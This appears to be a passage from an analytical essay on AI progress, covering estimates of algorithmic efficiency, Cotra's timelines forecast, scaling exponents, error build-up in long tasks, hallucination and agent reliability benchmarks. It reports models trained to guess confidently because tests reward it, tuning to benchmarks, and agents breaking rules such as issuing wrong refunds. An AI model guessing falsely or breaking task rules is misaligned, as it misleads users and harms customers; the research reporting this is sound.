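The range is so wide because the estimate depends heavily on how much extra compute normally raises a model's score. Suppose a new model scores 0.4 points higher than last year's model with the same training compute. If ten times as much compute normally adds 0.5 points, the improvement is equivalent to using 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about six times as much compute. If it normally adds only 0.25 points, the same improvement is equivalent to using about 40 times as much.

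In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher giving his personal view, used a simpler method. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. He estimated 20-fold overall, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

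Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the results varied too much for the method to be reliable. He suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Scher removed those models and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim. He still thought the estimate was too high as a measure of catching up, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. But he agreed that threefold was too low.

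### Methods that only pay off in large runs

All these estimates treat a better method as a fixed multiplier that helps small and large developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most of the changes individually improved efficiency less than twofold. Together they gave a gain of 7.9 times over the LSTM, an older type of network, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

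The exception was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew as the models improved, from about 8 times at one level of error to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to a typical large budget in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives an advantage of 352 times. At that budget, a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360 times. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20 times.

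If this is right, we can't neatly divide past progress between spending and methods, because the transformer and the larger training runs that developers kept buying each made the other far more effective.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that keeps training the same modern type of transformer with increasing compute. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of a plain transformer.

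These conclusions depend on extrapolating from very small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also overstate how much of the measured progress they explain. They compare their 3,360-fold gain for 2012 to 2023 with an older estimate of 22,000-fold, which covers only 2014 to 2023. At the rate they quote from the older study, the gain over eleven years would be more than 90,000-fold.

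Patel and Han (2026) ran another small-scale test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2025 text and recipe together were only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, much less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. The combined improvement works out to 1.57 times a year.

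However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is much more than either set of small experiments found, so methods may have helped small models more than those experiments suggest.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Performance held fixed | Period | Gain per year | Range |
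|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | one task only |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | combined benchmark score | to 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | score on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× (overall view) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | depends on budget |
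| Patel and Han | score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's prediction error | 2019–2026 | 2.5× | not given |

The lower figures mostly describe pre-training. They leave out reinforcement learning and other later stages, where much of the recent improvement took place. Benchmark scores reflect gains from those stages, but they also rise when developers tune a model to the tests.

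The highest figures measure how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. Once one company has trained a powerful model, another can use its answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Some of the progress Scher attributes to better methods therefore comes from another company's spending. Including it makes sense if the question is how soon a poorer developer can match a richer one, but it makes his figures much weaker evidence of how fast the leaders would improve without larger budgets.

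Training compute also leaves out part of the cost when a model does more of its work after training. Scher compares two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The second, from seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run.

Some estimates agree more closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. One is from the 2024 study of prediction error, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the price of running models. The three measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A severalfold gain each year seems likely, but I would not put much weight on any particular number.

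### Whether money buys methods

Finding a better method also takes compute, as Denain and Wu's figures for research spending suggest. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI research, the inputs that produce better algorithms include researchers, the AI systems that help them, and computing for experiments. If ideas are useless until somebody tests them, hiring more researchers without buying more chips will achieve little. The historical studies that Cunningham and colleagues review suggest that improvements get harder to find, so even a steady rate of progress takes a growing research effort.

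Large experiments matter because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, a method like the transformer may show only a modest advantage in a small test, and a developer without the compute for a larger one may drop it. According to Epoch AI, Gundlach's own experiments were so small because the project was short of compute.

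So money does buy methods, but less reliably than it buys chips. If two changes produced 88% of the gains over eleven years, a developer could pay for many experiments without finding another change that large. Spending on experiments works best when the results can be clearly scored. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better training text by trying different collections and measuring the results. A developer can't search this way for methods that make models dependable until it has a measure of dependability.

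AI systems might eventually find enough new methods themselves to keep progress speeding up without larger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, though they think it has been rising.

### The reasoning models of 2024

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch AI's figures, the early ones were about ten times as efficient as ordinary models on science and mathematics tests, so they count as a large improvement in method.

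But the method depended on earlier spending. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had already become good enough to solve some of the problems. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts almost never produces a success to learn from, while one that succeeds once in ten produces plenty. Epoch AI also thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

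Reasoning models also cost more to run because each answer takes more computing, so the new method moved part of the cost from training to use. It needed a large pre-training budget before it could work, but a developer that had only made its pre-training runs larger would have missed the tenfold gain. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over the year before its article even though training compute hardly grew, which is difficult to explain by spending on training alone.

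### Cotra's forecast after six years

Cotra's 2020 report made separate forecasts for spending, prices and efficiency, so we can compare each with what happened. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's output. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and efficiency to double every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and she gave it about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

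Alexander finds that she was fairly close on spending and prices. Her price forecast amounts to a gain of 1.3 times a year, compared with about 1.5 times for AI chips since 2023. Her forecast of slower spending growth after 2025 looks too cautious so far, since training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year. She also didn't account for training runs getting longer.

Her largest error was underestimating how fast methods would improve. Alexander puts her forecast for efficiency growth at about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 3.0-fold in Epoch AI's figures. Her assumptions had effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that error comes from efficiency and the rest from compute.

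Cotra based her estimate of efficiency gains mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She lowered the figure because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but can improve transformative AI only indirectly. Alexander says the figure was too low to begin with, because AlexNet's task was already easy and harder tasks leave more room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of her model.

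Tom Davidson updated the model in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander puts the largest training run of 2020 at about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate for a brain-sized network with 2020 methods was 3 × 10^34 FLOP, 300 billion times as much. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 21 years, in 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take about 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow.

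The corrected date still depends on an uncertain estimate of efficiency. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.57-fold, as in Patel and Han's experiment, the same calculation gives 2035. With the sixfold efficiency gain from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, it gives 2028 or 2029. Growth in compute is fairly well documented, but nobody has observed growth in efficiency in the same way.

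### What the critics got right

Yudkowsky had objected that a new kind of algorithm would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that this had not happened by 2026, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. He thinks reasoning models noticeably changed the trend but were not the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky meant. That is a matter of judgement, because reasoning models opened up a way to improve performance that a forecast of training compute doesn't cover. Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with expecting general AI sooner than Cotra did. Yudkowsky had argued that even if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then.

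The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's whole model was a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander disagrees, because a forecast can reasonably assume that a trend will continue and still usefully calculate when it will reach a certain point. But Nostalgebraist had also remarked in passing that Cotra's efficiency forecast came from a single paper on image classifiers, and that number turned out to matter most. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly in 2022 that efficiency would grow faster than Cotra had assumed. He also criticised her for using single values for efficiency and prices instead of ranges, which would have shown how uncertain the date was.

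Alexander is less convincing when he says Cotra's short-horizon estimate has been ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Her horizon is how long feedback takes to arrive in training, and a system trained with a short horizon can still do longer tasks, as OpenAI's Dota program did.

### What the forecast can't be tested on yet

General AI had not arrived when Alexander scored these forecasts, so he could check the growth rates but not how much compute general AI needs. He writes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", meaning other people's expectations, but Cotra's model probably helped shape some of those expectations. If training on the scale she estimated turns out not to be enough, her date would be wrong even with corrected growth rates. Davidson's other main prediction has not been tested yet either. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected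 AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Effective compute is also a poor guide to reliability, because it measures every improvement by the FLOP needed to reach a given prediction error or average score. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods, such as training a model to follow instructions, make it more useful without making pre-training more efficient. Effective compute also misses gains in consistency. A method that turned the erratic system into the steady one, leaving the average score at 80%, would add nothing to effective compute, even though users could then trust the system with eighty of the hundred tasks.

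## What extra computing does to error rates

Larger training runs usually reduce errors, and the rate at which they do so determines whether a developer can afford to buy quality.

### The price of fewer errors

Scaling laws usually take the form of a power law:

error = A × C^(−a)

C is the training compute, A is a constant, and the exponent *a* sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying compute by M multiplies the error by M^(−a), so dividing the error by ten takes 10^(1/a) times as much compute. The last column of the table starts from a run the size of Grok 4's, at $1.1 billion.

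| Exponent | Extra compute to halve the error | Extra compute to divide it by ten | Cost of the larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | $110 billion |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | $10^19 |
| 0.05 | about a million times | 10^20 times | $10^29 |

The first of these runs is within reach of the largest companies. The second would cost about 100,000 years of world output.

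Better methods reduce the computing needed to lower error rates. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, as in Alexander's figures, it would grow a hundredfold in two years and ten billionfold in about ten. But that growth includes a 3.6-fold yearly increase in actual compute, so the largest training run would have to become about 250,000 times bigger over the ten years, which limits on power supply alone make unlikely.

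### Mistakes in recognising images

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to measure the exponent from published results. They collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks, and compared each system's error rate with the computing it used.

In theory, statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. The networks in the study also need parameters to grow in proportion to the data, and training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute, which means error falls at best with the fourth root of compute (an exponent of 0.25).

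Real systems did much worse. On ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, compute grew with about the ninth power of performance (performance grew with compute to the power of 0.11). The 95% confidence interval for the growth in compute ran from the 7th power to nearly the 14th. Compute explained only 43% of the variation between systems.

The best ImageNet system at the time misclassified 11.5% of images after about 10^23 FLOP of training, which cost around $1 million. Thompson and colleagues projected that a 5% error rate would take 10^28 FLOP and $100 billion, and that a 1% error rate would take 10^37 FLOP and $10^20.

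These prices are less certain than they look. Going from 11.5% to 5% divides the error by 2.3. If compute grew with the ninth power of that improvement, it would rise about 1,800-fold, but the projection has it rising 100,000-fold. The larger increase matches the 14th power, which the paper got from a cruder measure based on the hardware used and how long it ran. With the ninth power, reaching 5% would have cost about $2 billion, which one company could pay. The paper also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about equally well but put the price at $10^19, more than anyone could ever pay.

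Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to use as much compute as their targets implied, but GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth of the first target of 10^28. Reaching that target would cost $22 billion at Denain and Wu's rates, instead of $100 billion. Developers have spent their compute on general language models, though, so this doesn't test the 5% forecast.

Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress would depend on more efficient methods. They estimated that three years of improvements in methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better methods alone would be equivalent to 1,800 times as much compute after about ten years and 100,000 times as much after fifteen. Their results imply that quality depends on spending if methods stay the same, and that better methods are the only realistic way to lower the cost.

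### Can language models become reliable enough for science?

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) applied the same reasoning to language models and reached a bleaker conclusion. They used exponents that OpenAI researchers published in 2020: 0.095 for the amount of data, 0.075 for the number of parameters and 0.05 for compute. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, has an exponent of 0.5, and scientists already consider it computationally demanding. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold improvement takes 10^20 times as much compute, so Coveney and Succi call it "intractable by any reasonable measure" to raise language models to scientific standards of reliability.

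One objection is that the published exponents describe *prediction loss*, not how often a model gets a task wrong. Prediction loss is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. After "she poured herself a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and no model can reliably predict which, so even a perfect model would have some loss.

Coveney and Succi partly accept this. They call loss a "pseudo-metric" and agree that a slightly wrong prediction often doesn't matter, especially in a passage of reasoning that the model can later revise. They think the difference would disappear if models had to do quantitative science, but they don't measure errors on such work.

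In a follow-up a year later, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answered a related criticism, that the small exponents come from ignoring the loss that no model can remove. With a floor included, the law becomes:

loss = floor + avoidable loss × N^(−1/3)

N is either the number of parameters or the amount of data. The exponent is now much larger. Succi and colleagues reply that the floor dominates in large models, so total loss still falls as slowly as before and the approach remains unsustainable.

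This reply seems to count against their own conclusion. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable. A thousandfold increase in N cuts the avoidable part by nine-tenths, from 0.3 to 0.03, although the total only falls to 1.73. If parameters and data both have to grow a thousandfold, compute grows a millionfold (an exponent of one-sixth). That is still a large increase, but it is far smaller than 10^20.

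Succi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. When data varies in *d* independent ways, halving the gaps between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples. They cite a theory by Sharma and Kaplan that puts the exponent at about 4 ÷ d, which is 0.04 for language models, where *d* is around 100. However, Succi and colleagues describe 4 ÷ d as a lower bound, so a large *d* doesn't prove that the exponent is small. They recommend models that build in knowledge of physics, which is a version of the methods claim.

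Direct comparisons show that loss is a poor guide to task errors, because it can improve much more or much less than accuracy. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports that loss fell smoothly on every task in two families of models. In proportional terms, loss improved about 48 times as much as accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while accuracy improved about four times as much as loss on arithmetic. The flat knowledge scores may not apply to models larger than those tested, but a buyer of compute can't use a loss curve to work out how much correct answers will cost.

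Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, suggest one reason why loss falls more slowly as models grow. They split cross-entropy, the usual measure of loss, into three parts and tested 32 models, the largest about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. Only one part shrank with model size, following a power law, and the other two hardly changed. The shrinking part makes up most of the loss in small models but less of it in large ones, so the fall in total loss can slow even while that part keeps improving.

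A more pessimistic possibility is that task errors have a floor too. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size or design. If that is right, neither more spending nor a better network could reduce errors below that floor. Reducing them further would require changing the task itself, for instance by giving the system more information.

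### How errors build up over a long task

A low error rate on single steps may still be too high for a long piece of work. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is p^n. At 99% per step, a system completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes them about 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the 99% system succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and the 99.9% system succeeds about 37% of the time.

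Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this argument in a 2023 debate at New York University, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. He argued that each piece is another chance to go wrong, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong somewhere.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same calculation to reach a more hopeful conclusion. The number of steps a system can complete with success rate *s* is:

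steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a system that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance at 693 steps. The second system would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, yet it can do tasks ten times as long. Investors who look only at short tests could therefore think progress has nearly stopped while the systems are becoming much more useful.

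This makes each reduction in errors more valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to achieve it. If the exponent for errors per step were 0.1, tasks ten times as long would still take ten billion times the compute. Progress has been much faster than that. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding that the length of software tasks models complete with 50% success doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, an exponent of about 0.5 would produce that rate. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of progress, but it is hard to reconcile with an exponent of 0.05.

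LeCun's calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that a system never corrects them. If a system makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A larger model that achieved this without correction might cost 100 times as much to train, or 10^20 times. But to notice its errors, the system needs some kind of verifier.

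### Adding numbers for a long time

Sinha and colleagues tested long tasks with an exercise that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of the first group, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink. This supports the claim that training cost is the limit, because the models could already do the task and size alone made them more reliable at it.

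The errors were not independent, however. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so a text full of mistakes leads to more mistakes.

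Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse when the conversation history contained errors, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Qwen3's reasoning models kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. For ordinary models, removing the old answers from the conversation reduced the problem. Asking a model to check its own work did not fully solve it.

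A larger model did not fix this fault, but deleting old answers did, at almost no cost, so the improvement clearly came from a better method. The reasoning models are a less clear case, because they also cost more to run.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six. With it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. These models are from 2025. The task is also artificial, since an ordinary program could do it perfectly and real work includes choices nobody has laid out in advance.

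### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) showed that a cheap model can complete an extremely long task if people organise the work well. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could reliably solve the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

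Their system has three parts:

- It splits the task into single moves. Each call to the model includes the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and asks only for the next move and the resulting position.
- It puts every move to a vote. The system keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other.
- It discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because such responses are more likely to be wrong.

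Suppose that each call gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The chance that the vote picks the right one is then:

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If the model is right 99.9% of the time and *k*, the lead an answer needs to win, is three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of even one error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle without a mistake using this lead and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

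Their formulas also give the computing needed for other success rates. The next table shows the amount needed for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Success rate of one call | Lead needed | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 votes | 3 |
| 99% | 4 votes | 4 |
| 90% | 8 votes | 10 |
| 60% | 42 votes | 210 |
| 51% | 421 votes | about 21,000 |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | no number is enough |

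Voting triples the compute needed to run the model. Without voting, the model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have the same chance. Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to that level by training alone would take about 400 million times the training compute with an exponent of 0.5, and 10^43 times with an exponent of 0.1.

The amount of computing needed also grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. It is proportional to s × ln(s), where *s* is the number of steps, because longer tasks need a slightly larger lead. If each call is 99.9% accurate, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of four instead of three, so it takes about 1,300 times as much computing.

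This depends on voting after every step. If each call covers many steps, two responses rarely agree exactly. At 99% accuracy, giving each call 1,000 steps would multiply the cost by more than 20,000. Sinha and colleagues took votes on the result of a whole series of additions, which may be why voting gave them only a small improvement.

The last row of the table matters most to the dispute because it shows that below 50% accuracy, voting makes a wrong answer more likely to win, and extra calls make that more likely still. With several possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but it still has to be the most common. Spending more on calls therefore improves reliability here only if the model is already more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one.

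Voting also requires the errors to be fairly independent. In two separate runs on 10,000 sample moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. But during the full puzzle, some moves produced repeated errors for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious responses reduced these repeated errors. If a model misunderstands the question, most of its responses may contain the same mistake, and then voting wouldn't help.

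Finally, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a strategy to follow and decided themselves what counted as one step. They say that finding good ways to split up a task automatically is an open question, and that some important problems may not divide into small steps at all. They had promising early results with a version that splits up multiplication problems by itself, but multiplication is easy to split and its answers are easy to compare.

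*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets the result as an example of the general principle that a network of unreliable parts can be reliable if its parts check each other at every stage. Its theory covers sound checks but not debates between AI systems, in which an argument can be persuasive, confident and wrong. So for tasks that divide into small, checkable steps, a method for achieving quality already exists, and using it adds a modest running cost. This experiment gives no reason to think that spending more money would achieve the same quality on other tasks.

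### Why models state falsehoods

As well as making errors on long tasks, language models invent facts in short answers, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a leading model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace part of the problem to pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The chance that the next birthday mentioned is one of these missing ones can be estimated at about 20%, using a statistical rule due to Alan Turing. A model that has learned to write fluently about birthdays will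 still give a date, and nearly every possible date is wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that under these conditions the model's error rate will be at least about 20%, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

This limit applies to networks of any size because it comes from what is missing from the text. A longer training run on the same text wouldn't help. More text might help if it included the missing birthdays, but it would always lack some rarer facts.

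The proof doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because it covers only models that give answers with the same frequencies as their training text, which pre-training encourages. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it can handle and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but would be much less useful than a language model.

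Some errors have a different cause, and better methods have already removed them. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten separate times how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model probably trained on similar data, spells the word out letter by letter and correctly answers one.

Developers try to reduce hallucination in later training, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the way they test models encourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting uncertainty earns. A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't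 know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating in each question how confident the model should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 80% confidence, it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

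Changing how tests are scored costs very little compared with a training run, so this part of the problem is almost entirely one of method. It also requires coordination, because a developer who trains a model to admit uncertainty will get lower scores on everyone else's tests.

A similar remedy has worked in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave models some reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, including on a set of mathematics problems. Larger models lost less performance, so the method seems to work better as model size increases.

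A model that declines to answer a question avoids an error but leaves the work undone. Suppose a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right and 30 wrong, and after retraining it gets 65 right and 10 wrong and declines 25. Its answers are now right 87% of the time instead of 70%, and a person can take over the 25 questions it declined, so it is a much better assistant. But it is no closer to doing the whole job alone, because it gives five fewer right answers than before.

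## Tests that run the same agent many times

Running each task once measures how often a system is right, but researchers have to repeat the same tasks to find out how consistent it is. They mostly do this with *agents*, which are language models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a database, so that they can work through a task in many steps.

### At least once or every time

Researchers commonly score repeated attempts in two ways. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* counts it only if all of them do. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

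pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

The same agent, with an 80% success rate, looks nearly perfect on one score and poor on the other. Which score matters depends on whether the user has a verifier. A programmer with a good test suite can rerun the agent until its code passes, which takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the better result costs little extra. But if an agent handles refunds and nobody checks them, each customer gets one attempt, and extra attempts don't help.

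### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web or working with files, at three levels of difficulty.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

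Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off random word choice, so any remaining variation came from causes such as rounding differences and server load. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and used a separate language model to check for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

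They scored the four properties of reliability from 0 to 1:

- *Consistency* covers results, actions and running costs.
- *Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.
- *Predictability* is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- *Safety* is 1 minus the share of runs that break a rule, multiplied by how serious those violations are on average.

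The part of consistency that concerns results has a simple formula for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)^2

At p = 0.5 the score is 0, at p = 0.8 it is 0.6^2 = 0.36, and at p = 1 it is 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its result never changes. That helps explain why the weakest agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of the results, scores 0.80 on this measure despite an accuracy of only 16.7%.

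An early version of the paper had an error that scored any task with mixed results as zero, even if four of five runs succeeded. Correcting it raised the scores, but reliability still improved much more slowly than accuracy.

The dashboard also shows how consistent real agents are. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would have an average consistency score of about 0.49 over five runs, while one that always solved the same 80% of tasks would score 1. The most accurate agent on the dashboard solves 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.85. It would get about that score if it got the same result every time on four-fifths of the tasks and had a 50% chance of success on each of the rest.

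### Uneven improvement

Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches their success rate. Calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, and a score of 0.36 means that confidence and success rate differ by 64 percentage points on average. Safety also improved, with the latest models breaking the fewest rules. The share of runs without a violation ranges from 67% to 99%, and the most common violation is still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

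The agents made less progress on *discrimination*, or whether they are more confident about the tasks they get right. The score is the chance that an agent stated higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence levels would score about 0.5. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and solves 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Scores on the dashboard run from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score.

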